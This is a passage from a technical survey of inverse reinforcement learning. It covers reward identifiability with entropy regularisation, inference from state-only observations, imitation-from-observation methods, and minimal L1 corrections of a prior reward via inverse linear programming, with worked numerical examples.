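In this formula log π_E is the vector of log-probabilities. Cao and colleagues proved directly that for each V there is exactly one reward under which the expert's policy is optimal and V is its value function, with the entropy bonus included. They also give a count that makes the result plausible. A process with |S| states and |A| actions has |S||A| rewards, the policy supplies |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, and the remaining |S| numbers are the potential.

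This set has the same directions as the one for a fully random expert under plain optimality, but entropy shifts it by β·log π_E, so it now depends on the expert's action probabilities. If the expert stays in state 1 half the time, the two actions there are equally good. If it stays 1% of the time, moving is better by β·log 99, about 4.6β.

Entropy thus makes it possible to recover the true reward of the example. With β ≈ 0.109, an agent with the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) stays in state 1 on one visit in a hundred and moves out of state 2 on about one visit in a million. The observer needs both probabilities. If the observer estimates the second as one in a thousand and uses shaping to set the rewards for moving to zero, the recovered reward is about (−0.25, 0, 0.5, 0). The formula also requires β, since without it the scale of the reward is unknown. The formula does not apply to the original,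 deterministic expert, whose behaviour is not optimal for any reward when the objective includes entropy.

Economists reach the same formula without assuming that the agent values randomness. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent sees a private random bonus for each action, then takes the action with the highest total value, including the bonus. The choice looks random only to the observer, who does not see the bonuses. Kang proves that if the bonuses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, the model implies the same choice probabilities as the entropy model with β = 1. The two models therefore cannot be distinguished using data on states and actions, however much is available.

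### Regularisers that leave actions unused

Identification up to shaping depends on the penalties vanishing, and many regularisers do not guarantee this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With entropy and β = 1, the expert chooses the actions with probabilities 0.12 and 0.88. The log of their ratio is 2, so the observer recovers the difference between the rewards exactly. With the regulariser f(d) = ½·(d₁² + d₂²), the expert always takes the second action, and the observer learns only that the second reward exceeds the first by at least 1.

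If the second action is worth Δ more than the first, with Δ between −1 and 1, the quadratic regulariser leads the expert to take it with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which reveals Δ. Outside that range the expert always takes the better action, so its policy doesn't reveal how much better that action is. Sparse Tsallis entropy, a regulariser used to obtain policies that ignore poor actions, has the same drawback. For the unconstrained problem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the reward is identified up to shaping if the gradient of f grows without bound as the occupancy measure approaches the boundary of Φ.

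Even with entropy, the reward difference can't be identified when a limit on the policy binds. Suppose a rule in the same one-state example allows the second action at most three quarters of the time, so the expert chooses the two actions with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. An observer who overlooks the rule infers a difference of log 3, about 1.1, although the true difference is 2. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least log 3, because the expert would behave the same way for any larger difference.

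### Removing the potential

With entropy regularization, an expert's policy determines the reward up to one unknown number per state. Cao and colleagues show that a second expert can resolve these unknowns if it has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transitions. Each expert's policy confines the reward to a shifted copy of that expert's space of shaping rewards. If the two spaces have only constants in common, the reward is determined up to a constant. In the running example, changing the discount factor is enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same two-expert setting and extends it to three environments. Cao and colleagues warn that the linear system for the potentials may be badly conditioned, in which case small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

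A deadline can take the place of the second expert. An agent with a fixed number of decisions left changes its policy as the end approaches, and each step gives the observer a different mixture of immediate and future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that observing this policy can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. In a deterministic process whose start state has an action that loops back to it, it is enough for the agent to have one more decision than the number of moves needed to reach the farthest state. In the example, two decisions are enough for an agent that starts in state 1.

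This advantage disappears if the reward can change from step to step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) describe the feasible set for that case, which has one free parameter for each state at each time step. They also give an exact polynomial-time algorithm for finding the feasible reward that changes the fewest times.

Other recent papers accept that one expert's behaviour cannot identify the potential, and fix it by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that shaping leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, so more data cannot help. It then imposes a normalisation that selects one reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares representative, which gives its error bounds a definite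 target. Kang presents an older solution by the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), which assumes that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in each state. These |S| rewards determine the |S| potentials, because the equations V(s) − γ·(expected V of the next state) = r − β·log π_E for the anchor actions have a unique solution. The accuracy of the inferred rewards therefore depends on the accuracy of the assumed anchor rewards.

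Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identification results from finite processes to very general, possibly infinite, sets of states and actions. They also clarify the case where an algorithm picks the potential V = 0, which makes the reward β·log π_E. They prove that searching among rewards of the form β·log p, where p is a policy from some class, is equivalent to fitting a policy from that class to the data by maximum likelihood. Like the earlier shaped reward that was zero on the expert's actions, β·log π_E leads an agent to copy the expert's choices under any transitions. The agent's value, including entropy, is zero in every state, so it doesn't matter where its actions lead.

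## Behaviour observed without actions

Records of an expert often contain states but no actions. A video of a person pouring water shows where the hand goes but not the muscle forces that move it. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that learn from such records and gives another reason to do without actions. A slow robot cannot copy the actions of a fast one, although it may be able to pass through the same states. In the inverse linear program, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the state occupancy ρ, but not the expert's occupancy measure d_E.

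### The state-occupancy polytope

Collecting the state occupancies ρ = Eᵀd of all policies gives the state-occupancy polytope:

Φ_S = { Eᵀd : d in Φ }

Φ_S is a polytope because it is the image of a polytope under a linear map, and each of its corners is the image of some corner of Φ. In the running example, the four deterministic policies have the state occupancies (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2). Φ_S is therefore the segment from (1/4, 3/4) to (3/4, 1/4). The policy that always stays and the policy that always moves both have the state occupancy at its midpoint.

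The entries of ρ sum to one, so Φ_S has at most |S| − 1 dimensions. If every state has positive start probability, Φ has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, Φ_S then has at most 9 dimensions and Φ has 30. So if an expert also gives every action positive probability, infinitely many other occupancy measures have the same state occupancy.

On the boundary of Φ, a state occupancy can still determine the actions. Suppose the observer sees (1/4, 3/4). Starting in state 1 already accounts for a weight of 1/4, so the expert never arrives there. It must leave state 1 at once and never move out of state 2, and the only possible occupancy measure is (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0). If the observer sees (1/2, 1/2) instead, the flow constraints leave one number free:

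d = (x, ½ − x, x, ½ − x) with 0 ≤ x ≤ ½

At x = 0 the expert always moves, at x = ½ it always stays, and at x = ¼ it could be choosing between moving and staying with equal probability in both states.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Let R assign a reward to each state, so that the reward on state-action pairs is ER. For any d in Φ with Eᵀd = ρ, the reward ER explains d exactly when

R·ρ ≥ R·ρ′ for every ρ′ in Φ_S

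which means that R is in the normal cone of Φ_S at ρ.

The proof uses the identity (ER)·d′ = R·(Eᵀd′), which holds for every d′ in Φ. As d′ ranges over Φ, Eᵀd′ ranges over all of Φ_S, so the inequalities that make d optimal over Φ are the same as those that make ρ optimal over Φ_S.

If the observer is sure that the reward depends only on the state, they lose no information about the reward by not seeing the actions. But a state-only reward that makes one occupancy measure optimal also makes every other one with the same state occupancy optimal, so all the actions that any of them uses must be optimal.

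At (1/4, 3/4), the cone in the example is R(2) ≥ R(1), the condition that Ng and Russell's inequality gave for the full policy. At (1/2, 1/2), the cone contains only constant rewards because, as the normal fan showed, no other state-only reward makes it optimal to stay in both states or to move in both. An expert that always stays may dislike moving, but a state-only reward cannot express that.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a human who acts in a series of tasks and shows only the state occupancy each time, because a complete policy would include choices in states the human never reaches. The human maximises an unknown state reward plus a reward that the observer knows and can change from task to task. In the test environment, every state except one reference state has an action that stays there and an action that moves permanently to the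 reference state. If the human leaves state s, the unknown reward at s plus the added reward is at most zero, the reference state's value. If the human stays, the sum is at least zero. Each task therefore halves the range of possible rewards in every state at once. Starting from rewards between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine each of them to within 0.001. The known rewards also determine the scale of the unknown reward, which ordinary demonstrations do not.

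### Rewards that depend on the action

Without the restriction to state-only rewards, the observer must accept every reward that makes at least one matching occupancy measure optimal:

C(ρ) = union of N(d) over all d in Φ with Eᵀd = ρ

Each N(d) is a convex cone, but their union C(ρ) need not be convex. In the example, ρ = (1/2, 1/2) is consistent with both always staying and always moving. These two policies are at opposite corners of the quadrilateral, so their cones share only the shaping rewards. Every other d that matches ρ is in the interior, where only shaping rewards are feasible. C(ρ) is therefore the union of the two corner cones, which is not convex.

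The rewards (1, 0, 1, 0), under which the agent should always stay, and (−1, 0, −0.5, 0), under which it should always move, both explain the observation. Their average is (0, 0, 0.25, 0), under which the only optimal policy is to move in state 1 and stay in state 2. This policy produces the state occupancy (1/4, 3/4).

The two cones contain 13.4 and 29.6 per cent of random rewards, by the measure used for the normal fan, so seeing (1/2, 1/2) excludes the other 57 per cent. An observer who also saw the actions would exclude about 87 per cent if the expert always stayed and about 70 per cent if it always moved.

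In general, the union needs only the finitely many cones that belong to vertices of the set of matching occupancy measures. If a matching d is not a vertex, we can move it along a line inside this set until one of its positive entries reaches zero. Its support shrinks, so its cone can only grow, and repeating the step leads to a vertex. The number of cones can still grow exponentially with the number of states. If a process consists of n separate copies of the example, with equal start probabilities, and the expert divides its time equally between the two states of each copy, then in each copy the expert may be always staying or always moving. This gives 2ⁿ cones, or 1,024 for a process with 20 states.

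Testing a single reward is much easier and takes two linear programs. One finds the best return over all of Φ, and the other finds the best return over the occupancy measures that match ρ. The reward explains the observation exactly when these two values are equal. For the prior reward r̂ = (1, 0, 0.6, 0) and ρ = (1/2, 1/2), the matching occupancy measures return 1.6x, which reaches its maximum of 0.8 at x = ½. This is also the best return of any policy, so the observer has no reason to correct the prior. For ρ = (1/4, 3/4), the best matching return is 0.45 and the best return over Φ is 0.8, the same values as when the observer saw the actions.

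### Recovering actions from transitions

The two policies that share the occupancy (1/2, 1/2) look different on video, because one agent never changes state and the other changes state at every step. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert that goes round a circle clockwise and a learner that goes round it anticlockwise, where both visit the same states equally often.

Suppose, then, that the observer records the state-transition occupancy, the discounted frequency of each step from one state to the next:

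σ(s,s′) = Σ_a d(s,a) · P(s′|s,a)

Summing over s′ gives back ρ(s). In a visited state, dividing by ρ(s) gives the distribution of the next state, which is a mixture of the distributions that the available actions produce:

σ(s,·)/ρ(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(·|s,a)

If the expert follows a stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain with these transition probabilities, so longer sequences of states give no further information.

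The mixture determines the expert's action probabilities, whatever they are, if and only if the next-state distributions P(·|s,a) in each visited state s are affinely independent across actions. This means that Σ_a c_a = 0 and Σ_a c_a·P(·|s,a) = 0 hold together only when every coefficient c_a is zero.

To prove this, suppose that two policies give the same mixture in state s. The differences between their action probabilities sum to zero, both on their own and when weighted by the distributions, so if the distributions are affinely independent, the differences are all zero. Conversely, suppose that some nonzero c satisfies both equations. If a policy gives every action positive probability in s, adding a small multiple of c to these probabilities produces a different policy with the same mixture and the same state and transition occupancies, so the two policies cannot be distinguished from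 records of states.

With deterministic transitions, the condition is that different actions in a state lead to different next states. The example satisfies it, so the observer can recover d_E from the transitions and use the full cone N(d_E). In general, the condition fails if any state has more actions than possible next states.

Even when transitions are random, the expert's action probabilities can be recovered from the states alone. Suppose that in state 1, "stay" leads to state 2 with probability 0.1 and "move" leads there with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent remains in state 1. A single step from state 1 to state 2 could come from either action. But if the expert chooses "move" with probability m, it reaches state 2 with probability q = 0.1 + 0.7m, so m = (q − 0.1)/0.7. An error of 0.01 in the estimate of q therefore produces an error of about 0.014 in m. If the two actions led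 to state 2 with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55, the same error in q would produce an error of 0.1 in m.

Suppose the deterministic actions are restored and state 1 has a third action, "toss", which leads to each state with probability 1/2. Its next-state distribution is the average of the other two, so the condition fails. The observer cannot distinguish an expert that always tosses from one that stays half the time and moves half the time. The observer therefore cannot rule out rewards under which tossing is at least as good as both other actions, or rewards under which staying and moving are equally good and at least as good as tossing. An expert that always stays is still recognisable, because no other mixture of actions keeps it in state 1 with certainty.

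*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which two actions have the same next-state distribution. A reward that depends only on the transition cannot distinguish them, and the expert could have used either one. The observer learns only that the better of the two is optimal, and this condition makes the set of rewards non-convex.

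### When state-only rewards leave no shaping

Seeing the actions does not remove shaping from the feasible rewards, but restricting the reward to states may do so. The shaping reward for a potential V depends only on the state when, in each state, all actions lead to the same expected V. Let P_a again be the transition matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. Then the restriction leaves no shaping rewards except constants exactly when

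(P_a − P_b)V = 0 for all actions a and b only if V is constant

If only constant potentials satisfy the equations, the remaining shaping rewards are constant. Conversely, suppose a non-constant V satisfies them. Then F = V − γP_aV is a state-only shaping reward. F can't be constant, because if it equalled c in every state, V would equal c/(1 − γ) in every state. So F is a non-constant reward under which every policy is optimal. Cao and colleagues proved that the same condition, that only constant potentials satisfy the equations, identifies a state-only reward up to a constant when the expert's objective includes entropy.

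The condition also has a geometric form. When every state has positive start probability, the state-only shaping rewards are the vectors R for which R·ρ is the same for every ρ in Φ_S, and they form a space of dimension |S| − dim Φ_S. These rewards are all constant exactly when Φ_S has its largest possible dimension, |S| − 1. In the example, Φ_S is a line segment, so the condition holds.

The state-only reward is not identifiable if, for instance, every state is either a day state or a night state and every action leads from one kind to the other. With γ = ½, adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 2 from every night-time reward changes no decision, since each day's bonus cancels the following night's discounted penalty. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues call two states linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state. The state-only reward is then identifiable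 exactly when chains of links connect all the states, which fails in this example because no day state is linked to a night state.

With random transitions, links between states are not enough. Suppose that in each of three states, one action leads to state 2 and the other leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. All the states are linked, but the rewards (0, 1, 2) give an expected next reward of 1 under either action, so they never influence a choice. Cao and colleagues show that the criterion of links works again if each state has as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states. In this example, each state has two distributions and three possible next states.

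Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) relies on this restriction. It learns a score for each transition of the form g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. Kang proves that g is the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, links connect all the states, and training reaches its exact optimum. Under random transitions, the score depends on the state the agent reaches, whereas the expert's choice depends on an expected value, so the score may not fit the behaviour at all. Replacing h(s′) with its expected value repairs the fit, but identifying the reward still requires the condition on V.

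If the expert values entropy, has a state-only reward and visits every state, an observer who satisfies the condition on V needs neither actions nor transitions. All occupancy measures with the same ρ earn the same state-only reward, so the expert must choose the one with the most entropy. This measure is unique because the entropy regulariser is strictly convex on Φ in this case. The observer can compute it from ρ, which recovers the actions and so determines the reward up to a constant. The estimation algorithm in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) can likewise run on trajectories that list only the visited states if the reward depends only on the state.

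In the example, such an agent goes to state 2 with the same probability q from either state, because the two states offer the same futures. Its state occupancy has ρ(2) = ¼ + q/2, and its log-odds give

R(2) − R(1) = 2β · log[ q/(1 − q) ]

A state occupancy of (0.3, 0.7) thus means q = 0.9 and a reward difference of about 4.4β. Unlike the state occupancy, a full record of states and actions can show that the model is wrong. If an agent goes to state 2 more often from one state than from the other, no state-only reward can explain its behaviour in this model. Cao and colleagues test the general case with one linear equation for each state-action pair and |S| unknowns. They suggest a least-squares solution when the equations have no exact one, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

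### Imitation from states and transitions

Most methods for learning from states are designed to reproduce the behaviour, and a reward is at most a by-product. They adjust a policy until some distribution it produces matches the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO) trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions (s,s′) from the learner's and rewards the learner for transitions that look like the expert's, so it matches σ. LobsDICE also matches σ, but learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. SMODICE, introduced in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022), also learns from recordings but matches ρ. f-IRL (2020) matches ρ too, and learns a state-only reward in the process.

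A learner that matches the state occupancy ρ earns the expert's return under every state-only reward, but not necessarily under other rewards. If the expert in the example always stays and the true reward is r̂, the expert's return is 0.8. A learner that always moves has the same state occupancy but a return of 0. Matching σ prevents this because the actions in the example lead to different states. In general, matching σ guarantees the expert's return under every reward that depends only on s and s′, and under all rewards if the next-state distributions are affinely independent.

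The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, shows how much GAIfO gives up relative to methods that see actions. Comparing the learner with the expert, it splits as follows:

D(s,a) = D(s,s′) + average of D(a | s,s′)

The left side compares state-action pairs. The last term measures the disagreement about which action produced a given transition. Burnwal and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with identifying this term as the gap between the two objectives. The term is zero whenever each transition can come from only one action.

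SMODICE has a close connection to the planning program. In one version it chooses V to minimise

(1 − γ) · μ0·V + ½ · Σ_{s,a} d_O(s,a) · [ δ_V(s,a) + 1 ]²

where d_O is the occupancy measure of the recordings and the advantages use a state-only reward, which is high where the expert goes more often than the recordings do. The first term is the objective of the dual linear program. The second replaces the constraint that no advantage be positive with a quadratic penalty. The solution then weights each recorded pair by max(0, δ_V + 1), so the learner imitates the recorded actions with the highest advantages.

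The recordings contain actions but need not come from an expert. They are used to learn what the actions do, which the observer in the inverse linear program already knows from P. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) explains why such information is hard to do without. Estimating σ for a new policy without running it requires a model of the transitions to predict where that policy would go from each of the expert's states.

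Later methods change the distance measure or the source of the data. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, match ρ with a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart states are, and report better results than several earlier methods. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* matches σ with a planner instead of a trained policy. *Value from Observations* (2025) focuses on recordings from a poor policy, which the agent supplements with data it collects itself. The agent is not expected to outperform the expert. Burnwal and colleagues also describe a version of GAIfO that uses a diffusion model as its classifier, which made training more stable.

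These methods are of little use for recovering the expert's reward. In the planner-based method, the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's σ and the learner's. As the two converge, the ratio approaches 1 and the reward approaches zero everywhere, so at a perfect match every policy is optimal under the learned reward.

Matching can also fail if the learner's body or environment differs from the expert's. Suppose the learner's attempts to leave state 1 succeed only one time in four. Its state-occupancy polytope is then the segment from (0.4, 0.6) to (3/4, 1/4), which excludes the expert's occupancy (1/4, 3/4). The closest it can come is (0.4, 0.6), by always trying to leave state 1 and always staying in state 2. If the expert instead always moves, the learner can match its state occupancy (1/2, 1/2) but not its transitions, and may match the occupancy by never moving.

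## The smallest total correction of a prior reward

Many rewards, including the zero reward, explain any given expert behaviour. An observer with a prior reward r̂ can choose the one that changes r̂ least. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, take this approach to finite decision processes. They contrast it with apprenticeship learning, which seeks a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in some class. They argue that when the expert is optimal, apprenticeship learning picks an arbitrary feasible reward, whereas a prior gives a reason for the choice.

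Junca and Leiva measure nearness by squared differences. The classical alternative is the weighted sum of absolute changes, known as the L1 distance:

minimise Σ_{s,a} w(s,a) · |r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| over all r in N(d_E)

Here N(d_E) is the cone of rewards under which the expert's occupancy measure d_E is optimal, and the weights w(s,a) are positive. A large w(s,a) means the observer trusts the prior's entry for (s,a) and is reluctant to change it.

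This problem always has a solution because the cone is closed and contains the zero reward. Junca and Leiva write that their version has no solution when the expert is suboptimal. That can be true if the observer restricts the rewards to a class with no feasible member, but the class in their algorithm, all vectors with entries between −1 and 1, contains zero.

### From absolute values to a linear program

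The absolute values are the only part of the problem that is not linear, and a standard substitution removes them. Write the change in each reward as a raise α minus a cut β, both non-negative. Together with the optimality condition, this gives

minimise Σ_{s,a} w(s,a) · [ α(s,a) + β(s,a) ] over α ≥ 0, β ≥ 0 and V

subject to r̂ + α − β + γPV − EV ≤ 0, with equality wherever d_E(s,a) > 0

If α and β were both positive for some state-action pair, subtracting the same small amount from each would leave the reward unchanged and lower the objective. So at most one of them is positive at an optimum, and α + β is the absolute change in that pair's reward. For a process with 10 states and 4 actions, the linear program has 90 unknowns and 40 conditions.

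Ahuja and Orlin credit Zhang and Liu with showing that the L1 inverse of a linear program is again a linear program. They extend this result to the weighted L1 norm and show how the dual of the inverse problem relates to the original problem. If some of the expert's variables must be whole numbers, however, deciding whether a correction within a given budget exists is coNP-complete in general, a known result restated in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (2025).

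Observing the expert's behaviour also matters. Suppose the observer knew only the expert's return and wanted a reward, from some given set, whose optimal return is as close as possible to it. Ahmed and Guan, in *The Inverse Optimal Value Problem*, prove that the corresponding problem for linear programs is NP-hard. Their construction amounts to a decision process with γ = 0. In state j, one action has cost x_j and the other has cost 1 − x_j, with x_j between 0 and 1. The minimum total cost is zero only if every x_j is 0 or 1, so linear constraints on the x_j can encode any problem of finding a 0–1 vector that satisfies linear inequalities.

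### One number per state

Most of the 90 unknowns are unnecessary, because the best α and β for a given potential V are easy to find. Let δ_V = r̂ + γPV − EV be the advantages under the prior. There are two kinds of state-action pair:

- If the expert uses the pair, the corrected advantage must be zero. The reward has to change by −δ_V(s,a), at a cost of w(s,a)·|δ_V(s,a)|.
- If the expert never uses the pair, the corrected advantage only has to be zero or less. The observer cuts the reward by δ_V(s,a) if that is positive and otherwise leaves it alone.

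The problem is therefore to minimise over V alone

Σ_{d_E > 0} w · |δ_V| + Σ_{d_E = 0} w · max(0, δ_V)

This is a convex function of |S| numbers. The first sum has the same form as a least-absolute-error regression that fits r̂ with shaping rewards. If the expert uses every action in every state, the second sum is empty and the corrected reward is the shaping reward nearest to the prior.

With the best V in hand, the corrected reward is

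r*(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − δ_V(s,a) if d_E(s,a) > 0 or δ_V(s,a) > 0

r*(s,a) = r̂(s,a) otherwise

Ahuja and Orlin give the same rule for costs. In terms of rewards, the observer raises the reward of a used action if its one-step lookahead value under V is below V(s), lowers the reward of any action if that value is above V(s), and leaves the other rewards unchanged.

Some minimizing V makes at least |S| of the advantages zero, because the objective is piecewise linear and has a minimum at a corner point. With this V, the observer leaves at least |S| entries of the prior reward unchanged.

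In the running example, the prior is (1, 0, 0.6, 0), and the expert moves in state 1 and stays in state 2. With unit weights, the function to minimise is

max(0, 1 − ½V(1)) + |½V(2) − V(1)| + |0.6 − ½V(2)| + max(0, ½V(1) − V(2))

| V | Advantages under the prior | Correction | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.2), the optimal values | (0, −1.4, 0, −0.2) | raise r(1,move) by 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (2, 4) | (0, 0, −1.4, −3) | raise r(2,stay) by 1.4 | 1.4 |
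| (0.6, 1.2), the expert's own values | (0.7, 0, 0, −0.9) | cut r(1,stay) by 0.7 | 0.7 |

All three corrections make the expert optimal. The last has the smallest total in the table, and the dual program shows that no other potential gives a smaller one.

### Redirecting the expert's flow

To derive the dual, write each cost as the result of a small maximisation. For a pair the expert uses, w·|δ| is the largest value of y·δ over all numbers y between −w and w. For a pair it never uses, w·max(0, δ) is the largest value of y·δ over y between 0 and w. The total cost of a potential V is then the maximum, over all vectors y within these limits, of

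y·δ_V = r̂·y − V·(E − γP)ᵀy

The observer wants the V that makes this maximum smallest. By linear programming duality, the order of minimising and maximising does not matter, so we can fix y first and minimise over V. If (E − γP)ᵀy is not zero, some V makes the expression arbitrarily low. Otherwise V drops out and r̂·y remains. The dual program is therefore

maximise r̂·y subject to

- (E − γP)ᵀy = 0;
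- |y(s,a)| ≤ w(s,a) for every pair;
- y(s,a) ≥ 0 wherever d_E(s,a) = 0.

The vector y describes a way to redirect the expert's flow. By the equations, the changes balance in every state, so d_E + t·y satisfies the flow constraints for any t. The sign condition ensures that y never removes flow where the expert has none. For small positive t, some policy therefore has the occupancy measure d_E + t·y, and the return under the prior rises at rate r̂·y as t increases.

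Any redirection that meets the conditions gives a lower bound on the size of the correction. Every feasible reward has the form r = (E − γP)V − λ, where the penalties λ are non-negative and zero on the support, so r·y = −λ·y ≤ 0. Hence

r̂·y ≤ (r̂ − r)·y ≤ Σ_{s,a} w(s,a) · |r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)|

In the example, y = (1, −1/2, −1/2, 0) adds flow to staying in state 1 and takes it from the two actions the expert uses. The flow balances in state 1, where ½·1 − ½ = 0, and in state 2, where ¼ − ¼ = 0. The gain of y under the prior is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. No correction can total less than 0.7, so cutting r(1,stay) by 0.7 attains this minimum.

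The dual also shows the effect of the weights. Stretching this y until it reaches the first of its limits gives a smallest total of

min{ 0.7·w(1,stay), 1.4·w(1,move), 1.4·w(2,stay) }

If the observer trusts the reward for staying in state 1 more than twice as much as each of the other two, changing one of those two gives a smaller weighted total. When those two have equal weights, any split of the 1.4 between raising r(1,move) and raising r(2,stay) gives the same total. Raising r(1,move) means the expert likes to move, while raising r(2,stay) means the expert likes to be in state 2, and the program gives no basis for choosing between these explanations.

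*Inverse Optimization, Part I* (Ahuja and Orlin, 1998) describes a second form of the dual, which uses the redirected vector d = d_E + y instead of y. It is the original planning problem with two changes. The variables must stay within a distance w of their observed values, and every inequality that has slack at the observed point is dropped. In the example, the solution is (1, −1/4, 1/4, 0), which is not an occupancy measure because it has a negative entry. The second change allows this entry because the expert uses "1 move", so the nonnegativity constraint on that variable has slack.

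### The distance to a cone

A vector y satisfies the sign condition and the balance equations exactly when r·y ≤ 0 for every feasible reward r, that is, when y lies in the polar cone of N(d_E). The bound above shows that the two conditions imply the inequality. Conversely, if r·y ≤ 0 for every feasible r, then y is perpendicular to every shaping reward, because a shaping reward and its negative are both feasible. This gives the balance equations. For each unused pair, the reward that is −1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere is also feasible, so y cannot be negative there, which gives the sign condition.

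The limits |y| ≤ w also come from a general construction. The dual norm of a vector y is the largest value of x·y over all x of length at most one in the original norm. If length is the weighted sum of absolute values, the dual norm is the largest ratio |y(s,a)|/w(s,a), so its unit ball is the set of y with |y| ≤ w. The dual program is thus a case of the following rule:

the distance from r̂ to a closed convex cone is the largest value of r̂·y over all y in its polar cone with dual norm at most one

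The rule holds for any norm. Researchers on repeated games use it to measure the distance from a player's average payoff vector to a target set. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) gives it for the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual, and *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (Kwon, 2020) extends it to arbitrary norms. To measure a correction by its largest single change, the observer would limit the sum of the |y(s,a)| instead of each one separately.

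The rule gives a formula for the distance from any prior to the cone. With unit weights, the allowed redirections in the example form a quadrilateral with corners at zero, (1, −1/2, −1/2, 0), (0, 1/3, −1, 2/3) and (1, −1/3, −1, 1/3). A linear function is largest at a corner, so the smallest total correction of a prior r̂ is the largest of four numbers:

- 0
- r̂(1,stay) − ½·r̂(1,move) − ½·r̂(2,stay)
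- ⅓·r̂(1,move) − r̂(2,stay) + ⅔·r̂(2,move)
- r̂(1,stay) − ⅓·r̂(1,move) − r̂(2,stay) + ⅓·r̂(2,move)

For the prior (1, 0, 0.6, 0) they are 0, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.4. When none of the last three is positive, the expert is already optimal under the prior.

Ahuja and Orlin compare the inverse problem with stability analysis, which starts from an objective vector inside the cone and looks for the largest ball around it that stays inside. For example, the reward (0, 0, 0.6, 0) had slack of 0.6 and 1.8 in the expert's two inequalities. Raising r(1,stay) uses up the slack fastest because that entry counts double in the first inequality. The absolute changes to the entries can therefore total up to 0.3, distributed in any way, and the reward will still explain the expert.

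### Why shortest paths are easier

In one well-known case, solving the forward problem is enough to find the smallest correction. A traveller takes a prescribed route P⁰ through a network, while the cheapest route between the same endpoints is P*. The problem is to find the smallest total change in link costs that makes P⁰ a cheapest route. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part II*, show that with unit weights this only requires computing the distance from the start to every node. The reduced cost of a link from i to j is its cost plus the distance to i minus the distance to j, which is the extra cost of reaching j through i instead of by a cheapest route. Cutting the cost of each link that is in P⁰ but not in P* by its reduced cost gives a smallest total correction.

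Their example is a network of 12 nodes where the prescribed route runs through nodes 1, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 12. The cheapest route costs 95. The four links found only in the prescribed route have reduced costs of 10, 10, 0 and 15, so the total correction is 35. The distances they list imply that the prescribed route costs 130, so the total correction equals the difference in cost between the two routes. The correction lowers the cost of the link from node 5 to node 8 from 5 to −5. If the costs are travel times, which can't be negative, the analyst has to add a lower bound on each of them, and the simple rule no longer applies.

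The proof that the rule is optimal starts by moving one unit of flow from P⁰ to P*. This changes the flow on each link by −1, 0 or 1, so it stays within the unit limits. The gain is the cost of P⁰ minus the cost of P*, and no total correction can be smaller than this. The reduced costs along P⁰ add up to the same number because the distances at the intermediate nodes cancel. In Burton and Toint's network, the prescribed route costs 31 and the cheapest costs 13, so the smallest total correction is 18.

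In a decision process, the optimal value function V* is the analogue of the shortest-path distances. No action has a positive advantage relative to V*, so raising the rewards of the expert's own actions until their advantages are zero always makes the expert optimal. But in the example this correction raises r(1,move) by 1.4, which is twice the necessary total.

The difference lies in how often each action occurs. A traveller uses each link of the route once per trip. In the decision process, an agent that stays in state 1 collects r(1,stay) at every step, while an agent that leaves collects r(1,move) only once. Cutting r(1,stay) by 0.7 therefore lowers the value of staying forever by 1.4. The ratio of the drop in value to the cut in reward grows with γ. If γ = 0.99 and the agent cannot leave state 2, correcting with V* = (100, 60) raises r(1,move) by 40.6, whereas cutting r(1,stay) by 0.406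 is enough.

The same effect may explain the result that surprised Erkin and colleagues, whose inverse program lowered the patient's rewards for waiting and left the post-transplant values unchanged. A patient can collect the reward for waiting in the same health state several times but has the transplant only once. If the objective weights both kinds of change equally, lowering the reward for waiting by one unit affects the decision at least as much as changing the post-transplant value by one unit. Their solution is then weak evidence of whether the patient dislikes life with the disease or overestimates life after the operation.

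The expert's own value function, which happens to be the best potential in the running example, is not a general remedy either. Take a process with γ = 0 and a single state, where four actions have prior rewards of 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the expert always takes the last. The function to minimise is

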